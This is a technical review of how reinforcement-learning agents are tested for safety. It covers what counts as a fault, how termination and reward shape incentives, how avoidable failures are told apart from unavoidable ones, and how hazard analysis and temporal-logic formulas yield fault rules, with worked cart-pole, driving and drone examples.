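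Ray and colleagues recommend a third measure for training, the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps. They use it to compare training runs of different lengths. They concede that an agent whose costs vary widely can have the same rate as one whose costs are steady, although the first is clearly less desirable.

If a violation ends the run, the run's total cost can only be 0 or 1, so the expected cost is the probability of a violation. A cost limit of 25 would have no effect, because no agent could exceed it.

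### A crash on the highway

In the driving task that Zolfagharian and colleagues used in the SMARLA experiments, a collision with another vehicle makes an episode unsafe and also ends it. Episodes otherwise last 30 steps. The agent controls a car on a three-lane highway and can change lanes, speed up, brake or do nothing. Of the 4,000 episodes that the researchers collected to train their monitor, 222 (about 5.6%) were unsafe.

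In this task, unlike in cart-pole, a tester could identify violations directly from the termination signal, because only a collision can end a run early. But this works only because the requirement is limited to collisions. A car that follows another dangerously closely for all 30 steps counts as safe by this definition.

The reward is less reliable. The agent gets 0.4 points for driving fast, 0.1 for staying in the right-hand lane and −10 for a collision, and the researchers rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. They don't give the formula, but if it maps −10 to 0 and the best possible step, worth 0.5, to 1, a step with neither bonus scores 10 / 10.5, or about 0.95, and a crash scores close to 0.

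A car that drives perfectly for 29 steps and crashes on the last one earns about 29 points. This is more than a car earns by driving slowly in another lane for all 30 steps without hitting anything, which is about 0.95 per step, or 28.6 in total. After rescaling, the crash penalty of −10 takes away only about as much reward as losing one ordinary step, even though it is much larger than the bonus of 0.4. An early crash lowers the total far more because the agent also loses the reward from all the remaining steps, which is up to 20 points for a crash at step 10.

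### What an agent learns from an ending

After a termination, the agent receives no more reward. Towers and colleagues explain that theorists usually represent this as a state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is 0. A violation that ends the run therefore lowers the agent's total reward if the remaining rewards would have been positive, and raises it if they would have been negative.

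Suppose 60 steps remain and the agent can either continue or commit a violation that ends the run at once.

| Reward per step | Continue for 60 steps | Violate and stop | Effect of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +60 | 0 | Loses 60 points |
| −1 | −60 | 0 | Gains 60 points |

Ending the episode at a violation discourages the violation if rewards are positive, even without an explicit penalty, but encourages it if rewards are negative, unless the designer adds a large enough penalty. At −1 per step, the penalty must be more than 60 points if the agent can commit the violation with 60 steps left, and more than 150 if it can do so with 150 steps left.

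The reward of −200 for crossing the left border in the custom Mountain Car serves as a penalty of this kind. If −200 is the total for the episode, crossing the border is always worse than reaching the flag. But a car that runs out of time also scores −200, so an agent that cannot reach the flag would have no incentive to stay safely in the valley rather than cross the border, unless its training discounts later rewards. The reported averages are consistent with −200 being the episode total. The agent's average reward was −126 and its average episode lasted 112 steps, and the gap of 14 points is about what one would expect if one run in eight crossed the border near step 90.

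If the run continues after a violation, as in Safety Gym, the agent neither loses future reward nor escapes future penalties, so only the separate cost can discourage violations.

#### Falling robots

In the simulated walking tasks Hopper, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid, a fall ends the episode. In HalfCheetah, which uses a two-legged running robot, the episode always runs to the time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020), a study of how the design of such tasks affects learning, explains that designers limit episode length to give the agent more varied experience. When He and colleagues count "unhealthy" endings in Hopper and Walker2D as safety violations, they therefore give a safety meaning to a signal that exists mainly to help training. The same rule would find no violations in HalfCheetah, even if the robot spent the whole episode on its back.

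The reward in these tasks usually includes a survival bonus for every step in which the robot hasn't fallen. Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D agents with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 and tested them all without it. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. Agents trained without a bonus had trouble discovering how to walk and tended to fall forward, while those trained with a bonus of 5 learned to balance but never took a step. Standing still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points in bonuses, and trying to walk risks a fall that would end them.

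All three agents trained under the same rule that a fall ends the episode. They learned to stay upright only when staying upright was rewarded, and when that reward was too large they stopped doing the task. A tester who counted only falls would record no safety violations for the motionless robot, much as a tester using the track-only definition would record none for a cart-pole agent that drops the pole immediately.

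#### Ending the run to enforce a limit

Some researchers use termination to make agents respect a constraint. In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022), training episodes normally end as soon as the agent violates a constraint. One task is a cart-pole with a reward of x² at every step, where x is the cart's position. The reward grows as the cart moves away from the centre, but the cart has to stop at around 0.9 to remain safe.

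A cart that waits at 0.9 earns 0.81 points per step, or nearly 810 over an episode of 1,000 steps. If the episode continued after a violation, a cart at 1.8 would earn 3.24 points per step, four times as much, so the agent would have an incentive to cross the limit. Termination reverses that incentive, because an agent that crosses at step 100 gains a fraction of a point on that step and loses about 900 × 0.81, or 729 points.

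The deterrent gets weaker towards the end of the episode, as it does on the highway. With ten steps left, the agent has only about 8 points to lose, and on the final step it has nothing to lose. An agent that can observe the remaining time could learn to cross the limit at the very end, like the Hopper agents that threw themselves forward at the end of a run. An agent that cannot observe the time cannot learn this timing, provided that its training treats the step limit as a truncation and still counts the reward the agent could have earned afterwards.

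## When is an unsafe ending the agent's own failure?

Some initial states lead to an unsafe ending whatever the agent does, so an unsafe ending alone does not show a defect in the agent. Suppose a tester starts the cart at 2.3 units, just inside the limit of 2.4, with the pole upright and the cart moving outwards at 3 units per second. In the standard simulator, a step lasts 0.02 seconds and one push changes the cart's speed by about 0.2 units per second. The cart covers 0.06 units in the first step. Even if the agent pushes back at once, the cart covers another 0.056 units in the second step and reaches about 2.416, which is past the limit.

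If the cart starts at the same place but moves at only 1 unit per second, the answer depends on the oracle. An agent that keeps pushing left stops the cart at about 2.36, but the pole tips over to the right while the cart is slowing down. This run passes under the track-only definition and fails under the either-limit definition. No sequence of pushes keeps the cart on the track and the pole upright. To stop a moving cart without losing the pole, the agent first has to make the pole lean away from the edge, so that pushing the cart back under the pole also slows the cart down. The agent can only create that lean by pushing towards the edge, and 0.1 units of track is too little for that.

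| Start, with the pole upright | Track-only | Either-limit |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre, moving right at 1 unit per second | Can pass | Can pass |
| At 2.3, moving right at 1 unit per second | Can pass | Cannot pass |
| At 2.3, moving right at 3 units per second | Cannot pass | Cannot pass |

A failure is avoidable if some sequence of actions from the same initial state would have passed. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, extend this idea to environments with random events. They write P(π, s) for the probability that policy π fails from state s, and P*(s) for the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from there. The state s reveals a bug in the policy if

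P(π, s) > P*(s)

When a car crashes in 30 per cent of runs starting from the same traffic situation, its policy has a bug if the best possible driver would crash in only 10 per cent, but not if that driver would also crash in 30 per cent.

But testers rarely know P*(s). *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) points out that deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as optimal planning. If testers could easily compute the best behaviour from every state, they would have little need to train an agent. In practice, they look for evidence that is easier to obtain and shows that a particular failure was avoidable. Researchers have found four ways to do this.

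### Agents that solve the hardest starts

Lin and colleagues accept a test case as valid only if some feasible sequence of actions passes it. They had widened the range of starting states in cart-pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, which could have let in impossible starts. They therefore checked that the most difficult cases in each range have a solution. They also published three "oracle agents", one per task, so that others can confirm that the failures they found were avoidable. (An oracle agent in this sense is a strong player of the task, unlike a test oracle, which only marks runs.)

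A passing run from the same start proves that the agent could have avoided the unsafe ending, provided that the random events are the same. Lin and colleagues meet this condition by fixing the random seed, the number that determines those events. Anyone who doubts a reported failure in the three tasks can check it by running the oracle agent from that start.

The inference from the hardest cases to all the others needs more support. In cart-pole, the hardest starts combine the extreme values of all four variables: 0.9 units from the centre, a cart speed of 0.3 units per second, a lean of 3 degrees and a rotation of 2 degrees per second. There is good reason to trust the inference here, because the equations of motion are almost linear while the pole is nearly upright. If one series of pushes prevents failure from one start and another series prevents it from a second, roughly the average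 of the two should work from the start halfway between. So if failure can be avoided from every combination of extreme values, it should also be avoidable from all the starts in between.

The Mountain Car results are less reassuring, because Lin and colleagues expected a car at rest near −0.5 to have the hardest task, but their agent's failures clustered around −0.3. This shows that intuition about the hardest start can be wrong. It doesn't mean that any of those starts is unsolvable, and running the oracle agent can settle each case. They published no oracle agent for the humanoid robot, whose starting range has 47 variables and therefore 2⁴⁷ corners (about 140 trillion), too many to check.

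If the oracle agent also fails, the tester learns little, since a better agent might still have passed. The check is also hard to use in practice because it requires an agent at least as good as the one under test in the situations where the tested agent fails, and a company that had such an agent would probably want to deploy it instead.

### Failing an easier version

Eniser and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the agent with itself. Their method needs pairs of states in which one is at least as easy as the other. They define a state t as a relaxation of a state s if, for every policy starting from s, there is a policy starting from t that succeeds whenever the first one does. On a two-lane highway, t could be the same traffic as s with one car removed. Any sequence of steering decisions that gets through the heavier traffic also works in the lighter traffic.

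If the agent passes s but fails t, the failure on t was avoidable. With random events, the argument is a chain of inequalities:

P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t)

The tester observes the first inequality by running the agent many times from both states. The second holds because no policy can do better than the best one, and the third because t is at least as easy as s. The tester can therefore conclude, without knowing P*, that P(π, t) > P*(t), which is the definition of a bug.

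For each state in their test pool, Eniser and colleagues try up to 500 easier or harder variants. They keep the changes small because a large one, such as removing every car, would reveal very little. An agent that copes with heavy traffic will almost certainly cope with an empty road. In three simple games with obstacles, they found thousands of bugs in well-trained agents.

Estimating probabilities takes many runs, so Eniser and colleagues usually fix the random seed and run the agent once from each state, which gives weaker evidence of a fault. Suppose a lorry ahead swerves right nine times out of ten and left otherwise. Overtaking on the left is the best decision, but under a seed that makes the lorry swerve left, it ends in a crash that another policy would have avoided. They call this a "seed-bug" and acknowledge that it need not be a bug in the full sense, although most of the states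 they found this way were.

The method also misses every flaw that makes the agent fail both versions. A cart-pole agent that always pushes left fails nearly every test under the either-limit definition, but this method would find hardly any bugs in it because it rarely passes the harder version.

Gross and colleagues found over 100 bugs in their cart-pole tests by reducing the pole's lean. They don't prove that a smaller lean is always easier to handle, and near the edge of the track it isn't. Suppose a cart at 2.2 units is moving right at 0.7 units per second while the pole leans 10 degrees to the left. To stay under the pole, the cart has to accelerate to the left, which stops it at about 2.35. If the tester straightens the pole, the agent first has to push right to make the pole lean left, and there isn't enough track for that. An agent that passed the first test and failed the second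 would count as having a bug, even though no agent could avoid that failure.

Most of the 100 bugs are probably real, because their starting states are far from where cart-pole episodes normally begin. But Gross and colleagues report that many involved unusual angles and positions, so they would be worth confirming with a second agent.

### Where a search had to turn back

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) look for the last moment at which the agent can still avoid an unsafe state. They call a state bad if every policy starting from it ends in an unsafe state with probability 1. A boundary state is not bad itself, but at least one action available in it can lead to a bad state. A cart about to run out of braking distance is in a boundary state, because only one of the two available pushes can keep it safe.

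A depth-first search through the game *Super Mario Bros.* finds such states. It tries one action after another until the character dies or finishes the level. After a death, it goes back to the previous state and tries a different action, and if every action from that state leads to death, it goes back further. The search produces one complete run that finishes the level and a list of the places on that run where it had to turn back.

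The same action can have different results because of random events, so the researchers repeat each action until they have probably seen every result. If the rarest result has probability p and they want to see it with confidence c, they need log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) repetitions. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this rounds up to 22.

Each test replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then hands control to the agent for 40 steps. The agent fails the test if it reaches an unsafe state in that time. Each test is repeated ten times. One agent, which could only run fast and jump to the right, failed about 10 per cent of the tests. Another, with the largest set of actions, failed about 38 per cent.

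The researchers deliberately don't start tests in bad states, since an agent in a losing position would fail whatever it did. The rest of the recorded run shows a way out of every boundary state, so a failure there was avoidable unless chance intervened. Unlike the other three approaches, the search also provides evidence that a state is lost, because it gives up on a state only after trying every action.

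One of their test suites is less strict. It tries all combinations of actions in the few steps before a boundary state, then hands over to the agent. Some of those combinations could leave Mario falling into a pit. The researchers discard a test if the replay consistently reaches the end of the game, but the game hasn't ended while Mario is still in mid-air, so some failures in this suite may be unavoidable.

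The method also has narrow coverage, because all the tests lie on or near a single successful run, and an agent that takes a different route through the level might never visit those places. The method also needs a task that a simple search can solve. In cart-pole, a search over pushes would have to find the right choice at hundreds of steps in a row, with no goal that would let it finish early.

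### Other agents as a check

Betten and colleagues use a set of other agents to decide which tests to keep. All of these agents play each candidate test. If at least one passes, the test has a solution, and its difficulty is the share of agents that fail. With 15 agents, a test that 14 fail scores 14/15. If all 15 fail a test, it scores 0 and the researchers discard it.

This gives the best available indication of how many recorded failures may be unavoidable. The researchers applied it to failures that MDPFuzz had found in the four MinAtar games. In Seaquest, 89 per cent of the failed tests were passed by at least one of the 15 agents, compared with 63 per cent in Breakout and 38 per cent in Space Invaders. A tester who reported 20,000 failures in Space Invaders would have evidence that about 7,700 of them were avoidable.

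The remaining 12,300 may not all be impossible. Betten and colleagues suspect that many are, because their agents play well. But they trained all of these agents with the same algorithm and script, so the agents may share a weakness, and the rule would then discard the tests that reveal it. The rule can also keep an impossible test, because an agent can survive the required ten steps in a position that is already lost.

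If another agent, such as an oracle agent, passes a test, the test has a solution, but a test that no agent has passed may have one too. Counting only the failures with a known solution therefore gives a lower bound on the number of avoidable failures, and counting all failures gives an upper bound. For Space Invaders, these bounds are 38 and 100 per cent of the recorded failures. Excluding failures without a known solution would also raise the number of tests needed to find a first failure.

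### Runs that should not be in the count

Some impossible tests come from mistakes in the testing software. Mazouni and Gotlieb found one in the original MDPFuzz code for Coop Navi, a task where several agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The fuzzer was supposed to store each initial state so that it could alter it later. Instead, it stored a reference to the live simulation, which changed as the test ran. The stored "initial state" therefore ended up being the final one, in which the agents had either collided or finished the task. The fuzzer then altered these final states slightly and used them as new starts. In cart-pole, this would be like starting a test with the cart already at 2.41.

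Tests that start from finished states tend to be very short, so many more of them fit into a fixed amount of time. After Mazouni and Gotlieb repaired the code, it ran less than half as many tests as before. With the flawed code, MDPFuzz found more failures than its simplified version, as its designers had originally reported, but the simplified version found more once the code was fully repaired.

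The finished states don't fully explain this reversal, because Mazouni and Gotlieb also fixed a second mistake. The fuzzer was meant to measure how much the reward changes when the starting state changes slightly, but it never loaded the changed state into the simulator. When they fixed only the stored states, MDPFuzz still outperformed the simplified version. The simplified version did better only after they fixed both mistakes.

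A simple check would have caught the first mistake. Before the agent acts, the tester applies the oracle to the starting state and rejects the test if the run is already over. Tappler and colleagues similarly discard tests whose replay consistently reaches a terminal state.

#### Replaced states in STARLA

The episodes STARLA produces may not be valid, because it recombines parts of old episodes that may not fit together exactly. When Zolfagharian and colleagues replay such an episode to check whether it really fails, they replace observed states along the way. They argue that this is acceptable because the states they exchange are similar.

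For most of an episode this is probably harmless, but near the edge of the track a small difference can decide the result. At 2.3 units, an agent can still stop a cart that moves outwards at 1 unit per second, but not one that moves at 1.6. If a replacement turned the slower cart into the faster one, the replay would end in a fault the agent hadn't caused. It is unknown whether this happens, or how often. Zolfagharian and colleagues could find out by rerunning each faulty episode from its initial state without replacements, and counting it only if the agent failed again.

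#### Old labels and old failures

Recorded results can also go out of date as an agent keeps training. When Xu and colleagues reran their recorded tests with the final agents, the pass-or-fail label changed for 2.0 per cent of tests in the parking task, 7.9 per cent in the humanoid task and 10.0 per cent in DonkeyCar.

These percentages understate the problem because most of the recorded tests were passes. The next table compares the number of changed labels with the number of recorded failures, estimated here from the published failure rates.

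| Task | Tests run again | Recorded failures (approx.) | Failures that now passed | Passes that now failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 118 | 71 (60%) | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 746 | 439 (59%) | 406 |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 594 | 227 (38%) | 291 |

In the parking and humanoid tests, about three in five recorded failures did not recur. Each new pass also shows that the earlier failure was avoidable, at least with some luck. The failure was a real flaw in an earlier version of the agent, but a tester would be wrong to report it as a flaw in the finished agent.

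Hundreds of humanoid and DonkeyCar tests changed from pass to fail, so improvement can't be the only cause. Some of these agents may have become worse in some situations, and some outcomes may vary from run to run. Xu and colleagues concede that labels from a single run remain noisy. Running each test several times would help distinguish between these two explanations.

Searches that start from recorded failures can also inflate the failure count by repeating them, and earlier evaluations included the repeats. Xu and colleagues built a failure predictor called DreamTest. In DonkeyCar, one version of it found an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 of them occurred on exact copies of roads where the agent had already failed in training.

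Xu and colleagues count only novel failures. This removes duplicates, but the count can still include failures that no agent could have avoided. If the road generator produced a bend too tight for any driver, each failure on a slightly different version of that bend would count as novel.

### The case for counting unavoidable crashes

Anyone who has to judge how dangerous a system is may object to leaving these failures out. If a cart runs off its track and injures someone, the person is injured whether or not a controller could have stopped the cart at the last moment. The system should not have been in that state. Tappler and colleagues start from the intuition that a safe agent "should not violate safety regardless of the situation it faces", even though they exclude lost positions from their tests.

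Much of this disagreement disappears once we know how the system got into the lost state. Whether a failure was avoidable depends on the episode's initial state. If an agent starts near the centre and drives itself into a position it can't recover from, its failure was avoidable, and it shouldn't be excused just because its last few actions made no difference. The cart in STARLA's rule R1, which is close to the edge with its pole far over, may be an example.

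The objection is stronger when the tester has placed the system in the lost state. The failure is then no evidence against the agent, but the state may still occur in use, for example because someone shoves the cart or another driver pulls out suddenly. The definition that Eniser and colleagues use suggests a way to record both the agent's faults and the overall risk. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 starts that reflect real use, the agent fails from 30 of them, and the best possible agent would fail from 10. The risk of failure is 3 per cent, and better training could remove 2 percentage points of it. No agent could remove the remaining point, which would require a change such as a longer track, a lower speed limit or a barrier.

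This calculation works only if each start occurs about as often in the test as in reality. Fuzzers and search tools deliberately look for bad starts, so the share of their tests that fail doesn't estimate risk, even if the tester removes the unavoidable failures.

When testers compare two agents on the same starts, counting unavoidable failures makes the relative difference between the agents look smaller. Suppose 10 starts are impossible, and the first agent fails 5 others while the second fails 20 others. The second agent then has twice as many total failures, 30 against 15, but four times as many avoidable ones.

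Developers who want to retrain an agent also need to know which failures it could have avoided, since it can't learn to pass an impossible test. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) used relaxations, or easier versions of a state, to choose extra starting states for training. They widened the definition of a bug to include any state from which the agent could expect a higher reward by acting differently, even if the episode didn't end unsafely. To find these bugs, they ran the agent several times from a state and from an easier version of it, and recorded a bug if the agent earned less from the easier version in every pair of runs. Training from these states clearly reduced the number of bugs in Lunar Lander and a highway task. The benefit was modest in two other environments, and results were mixed in the remaining two.

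## How can a fault definition be derived from requirements?

In the SMARLA paper, Zolfagharian and colleagues write that an unsafe state may lead to damage or harm "depending on the environment". A tester can apply this by first describing the machine that the simulator represents and working out what could go wrong with it, then writing a fault rule in the simulator's variables.

### From a loss to a limit

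Safety engineers have an established method for the first part of this work, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines a loss as a violation of something that a stakeholder values, and a hazard as a state of the system that could be a source of harm. In a roof repair, for example, a worker's death is a loss and the steep, bare edge is a hazard.

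In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a simulated drone that learned to deliver packages in a forest. The losses they want to prevent are injury, damage to property, damage to the drone and a failed mission. One hazard is that the drone gets too close to an obstacle. The matching constraint is a minimum distance of 0.25 metres, which a laser sensor on the drone can measure. They take this figure from the drone's operating requirements and don't explain its origin any further.

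They also list failure to reach the destination as a hazard, presumably because a failed mission is one of their losses. By the same reasoning, a fallen pole is always a loss in cart-pole, since the mission is to balance the pole. The tester still has to find out whether the fall causes any other loss.

Senczyszyn and colleagues also repeat a test from the STPA handbook. A hazard must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and must not be a state that the system normally has to enter to do its job. In cart-pole, a lean of two degrees does not count as a hazard under this test, because the pole has to lean a little whenever the cart changes direction.

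A second published analysis, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), concerns a wheeled delivery vehicle. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues used HAZOP, a structured review of how a system might deviate from its intended behaviour. They concluded that a total of about 20 time steps in certain zones during a mission could put the cargo at substantial risk. They also limited collisions, partly because staff fetching a damaged vehicle would be at risk, a danger the simulator could not have shown.

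### Two rigs, one simulator

No hazard analysis of cart-pole seems to exist, but an invented example shows how one would work. In the standard simulator, the cart weighs 1 kilogram, the pole weighs 0.1 kilograms and is 1 metre long, and each push has a force of 10 newtons. Multiplying both masses and the force by 50 leaves every acceleration unchanged, so the same simulator also describes a very different machine, with a 50-kilogram cart, a 5-kilogram pole and pushes of 500 newtons.

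The light rig has those standard values and fragile end stops, which the cart touches when its centre is 2.4 metres from the middle of the track. The heavy rig has a 5-kilogram pole on a 50-kilogram cart and solid buffers at the ends of the track. People work beside it, and a frame on the cart keeps them at least 0.5 metres from the pole's pivot in either direction along the track.

| Step | Light rig | Heavy rig |
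|---|---|---|
| What could suffer harm | The end stops | People beside the rig |
| How it could happen | The cart runs into a stop | The pole swings out past the frame |
| Requirement | The cart must not reach a stop | The pole must stay inside the frame |
| Variables that show it | Position | Angle and position |
| Limits | 2.4 metres | 30 degrees; 2.4 metres |
| Time span | Until the cart stands still | Until the pole is at rest |

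On the light rig, the position limit matches the simulator's only because the stops happen to be there. The rule may also be too strict. If a stop can absorb half a joule, a cart and pole together weighing 1.1 kilograms will break it only above about 0.95 metres per second, since ½ × 1.1 × 0.95² ≈ 0.5. A tester who records the cart's final speed can separate harmful impacts from gentle ones.

On the heavy rig, the angle limit follows from the frame. The tip of a 1-metre pole is sin θ metres to the side of the pivot, which reaches 0.5 metres at 30 degrees. The position limit has a different purpose than on the light rig. The buffers can take the impact, but the pole keeps moving when the cart stops. If the cart hits a rigid buffer at 1 metre per second, an upright pole starts to rotate at 1.5 radians (86 degrees) per second and passes the frame in less than a third of a second.

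The simulator ends episodes too early for both rigs. When the pole passes 12 degrees, the light rig's cart may still be rolling towards an end stop, and the heavy rig's pole is still well inside the frame. The tester therefore has to let the simulation continue and specify what the machine does after a fall. The standard track has no friction, so a cart with its motor off would usually drift to one end, and most falls would become track exits. With a good brake, few falls would lead to exits.

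If the pole falls in the middle of the track and the brake stops the cart, the light rig passes the safety test and the heavy rig fails it, even though the simulator's output is the same for both. The track-only definition therefore suits the light rig, while the heavy rig needs the either-limit definition with a wider angle.

### Severity, malfunction and poor performance

Car industry standards connect hazards with their consequences. They apply only to road vehicles, but their distinctions are useful for the rigs. Under ISO 26262, engineers combine a hazard with an operating situation to get a "hazardous event", such as headlights failing on a dark, winding road. According to the consultancy Kugler Maag, they then rate how severe an injury could be (from S0 to S3), how often the situation arises, and whether someone can still avert the injury.

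On this scale, the heavy pole gets a high severity rating only if it could hit someone. A broken end stop is rated S0, the class for events without injuries, so the damage that justifies STARLA's cart-pole rule might not count as a safety matter. STPA is broader because its losses can include property damage.

The two main standards also cover different causes of a bad ending. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronic systems, including software faults. The Swedish edition of its third part, SIS's *SS-ISO 26262-3:2018* (2018), excludes the systems' "nominal performance", meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers what this leaves out. In its introduction, ISO (2022) explains that a system can behave hazardously without any fault of the kind ISO 26262 covers, and it assigns insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448.

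| Why the cart hits the stop | Classification |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses left, but a broken motor controller pushes right | Malfunction (ISO 26262) |
| The agent acts as it learned to, but reacts too late | Performance insufficiency (ISO 21448) |
| Nobody specified that the cart must avoid the stops | Insufficiency of specification (ISO 21448) |

A learned policy's error would therefore normally come under ISO 21448, as an insufficiency rather than a fault, although ISO concedes that one could interpret such insufficiencies as systematic faults. Most of STARLA's track exits probably result from a late reaction, but the third row may also apply, because the standard reward includes no extra penalty for leaving the track.

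Some researchers use "fault" only for malfunctions. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, created 3,000 faulty cart-pole runs by sometimes replacing the policy's chosen action with a different one. If the cart leaves the track in such a run, the policy may have made no mistake.

### Writing the rule as a formula

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives its building blocks: comparisons such as x ≥ 0.5, the words "not" and "and", and operators that refer to a time interval. Two common operators are G, for "always", and F, for "eventually". With x as position and θ as the pole's angle, the safety rules for the rigs and the usual Mountain Car rule are:

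- Light rig: G(|x| ≤ 2.4)
- Heavy rig: G(|x| ≤ 2.4 and |θ| ≤ 30°)
- Mountain Car: F₍₀,₂₀₀₎(x ≥ 0.5), where the subscript gives the first and last step

The time interval needs as much care as the limit. In a cart-pole task from *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent has to balance the pole near one position from time 400 to 500 and near another from 900 to 1,000. The formula sets no condition between 500 and 900, so it would allow the pole to fall then if the agent swung it back up in time. Such a fall may be fine for the task but would be dangerous on the heavy rig.

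A precise formula can also be wrong. Imrie and colleagues number the outcomes of a mission so that 2 means a collision and 3 means arrival. Their printed formulas require outcome 2 with a probability of at least 0.6 and outcome 3 with a probability of at most 0.1, which means the vehicle must crash in most missions. This is probably a slip in the numbering, since the reported results fit the intended meaning, but a test oracle that used the formulas as printed would fail a vehicle that usually arrives.

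#### Measuring near misses

The same formulas can produce a number, called robustness, instead of a pass or a fail. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes robustness as an approximate signed distance that is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. For the light rig, the distance at any moment is 2.4 − |x|. Since the rule must always hold, the run's robustness is the smallest of these distances. The table gives five readings from an invented run where the cart nears the right-hand stop and turns back.

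| Time (seconds) | Position (metres) | 2.4 − \|x\| | Angle | 30° − \|θ\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 8° | 22° |
| 0.3 | 1.95 | 0.45 | 3° | 27° |
| 0.6 | 2.20 | 0.20 | −4° | 26° |
| 0.9 | 2.28 | 0.12 | −9° | 21° |
| 1.2 | 2.15 | 0.25 | −5° | 25° |

The run passes with a robustness of 0.12 metres. The heavy rig's rule joins two conditions with "and", so its robustness is the smaller of the two distances. But 0.12 metres and 21 degrees can't be compared directly because their units differ. If the tester divides each distance by its limit, the results are 0.05 and 0.70, so the combined robustness is 0.05. The tester could choose a different scale, so it is useful to report both original distances as well.

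For "eventually", the calculation takes the largest distance instead. In Mountain Car, a car that never gets past −0.4 has a robustness of −0.9, while one that reaches 0.45 has a robustness of −0.05. Both have a total reward of −200.

In cart-pole, robustness is more informative about passes than about failures. The simulator stops at the first reading beyond the limit, and a cart moving at 1 metre per second covers only 2 centimetres per step, so its robustness can be no lower than −0.02, however much damage the impact would do. For failures on the light rig, the final speed is more useful.

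In the drone study, Senczyszyn and colleagues tested the drone 20 times with a single tree and no wind. It succeeded every time, but it violated the minimum distance without hitting anything. They give such approaches a penalty of −5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25, where d is the distance in metres, so the penalty is −1 at 0.20 metres and −5 at contact. A test that counted only collisions would have found no faults. The researchers still conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to these, which is hard to reconcile with their own constraint. However, they did add a penalty for such approaches to the reward for further training.

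### What happens if the limit moves?

Designers often choose a simulator's limits to end unproductive runs, not to mark harm. The 12-degree limit in cart-pole doesn't even mark the point where control is lost. If the pole is momentarily still and there is enough track, a steady push can bring it back from any angle up to the one where

tan θ = F / (M × g) = 10 / (1.1 × 9.8) ≈ 0.93

Here F is the force of a push, M is the combined mass of cart and pole, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The result is about 43 degrees. Imrie and colleagues separate such limits from their requirements. In training, they let episodes run for 500 steps to help the agent explore, although the vehicle's battery lasts only 250. In the tests, a run ends when the battery is empty.

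A tester can check how much a result depends on a limit by changing the limit slightly. Suppose the tester runs two agents 1,000 times each and records the cart's greatest distance from the centre in each run.

| Runs in which the cart passes | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 metres | 50 | 60 |
| 2.3 metres | 62 | 64 |
| 2.2 metres | 110 | 70 |

Agent E looks slightly safer at 2.4 metres but is clearly worse at 2.2 metres, because it often turns back at the last moment. If the real stop might be 10 or 20 centimetres closer than the drawings show, the tester shouldn't recommend agent E based on the first row. The uncertainty in the physical measurement seems a sensible guide to how far to move the limit, though none of the studies proposes a distance.

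A tester can tighten a limit without running new simulations. For example, counting the runs with a robustness below 0.1 metres shows how many would fail at a limit of 2.3 metres. To loosen a limit, the tester has to change it in the simulator and run the agent again, because the existing records end at 2.4 metres and 12 degrees.

In the vehicle study, Imrie and colleagues require the vehicle to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions. They accept a success rate of 60.2 per cent over 1,000 trials as satisfying the requirement. When the vehicle started close to the obstacle, it succeeded in 57.6 per cent of 250 trials, which they treat as a failure. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way for the first result and 6 for the second, so in both cases the true rate could easily be on the other side of 60 per cent.

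Their limit of 20 steps in the unsafe zones applies to each mission, but they report averages, such as 15.5 steps in the general tests, which don't show how many missions exceeded the limit. The average of 23.5 steps from starts near the obstacle does show that at least some of those missions exceeded it.

Zolfagharian and colleagues say that the thresholds guiding STARLA's search, such as a 95 per cent predicted probability of a fault, depend on the context and need tuning. Testers can reasonably tune these thresholds until the search works well. But if they tuned the limit that defines harm in the same way, they would be choosing the definition that produced the most faults.

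### Tracking several kinds of fault

The heavy rig needs separate counts of falls and track exits because the remedies differ. A wider frame would help with falls, and softer buffers would help with exits. Zolfagharian and colleagues say that STARLA could handle multiple types of fault by predicting the probability of each type separately and using each prediction as a separate search target. Their genetic algorithm can work with many targets at once and keeps every episode that meets at least one, so it would keep a run with a likely fall even if a track exit was unlikely.

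They call this extension straightforward, but they tested only one type of fault per task, and rare types could be harder to predict. In cart-pole, their predictor became less accurate when it had fewer than 670 episodes to learn from. If about a third of those 670 were faulty, as in their full dataset, they included roughly 230 examples of a track exit. A fault that occurs in 1 per cent of episodes would supply about seven examples in the same number of episodes.

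If the simulation continues after the first limit is crossed, one run can contain both a fall and an exit. The two counts can then add up to more than the number of failing runs, so the tester should report that number as well.

### What readers need to score the runs again

None of these researchers proposes a standard for reporting on testing campaigns, so the recommendations in the next table are inferences. The first four, though, build on what researchers or standards bodies already do.

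| What to report | Why readers need it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs for each ending, by cause | To apply their own definition of a fault | Imrie and colleagues record arrivals, collisions and time in unsafe zones separately |
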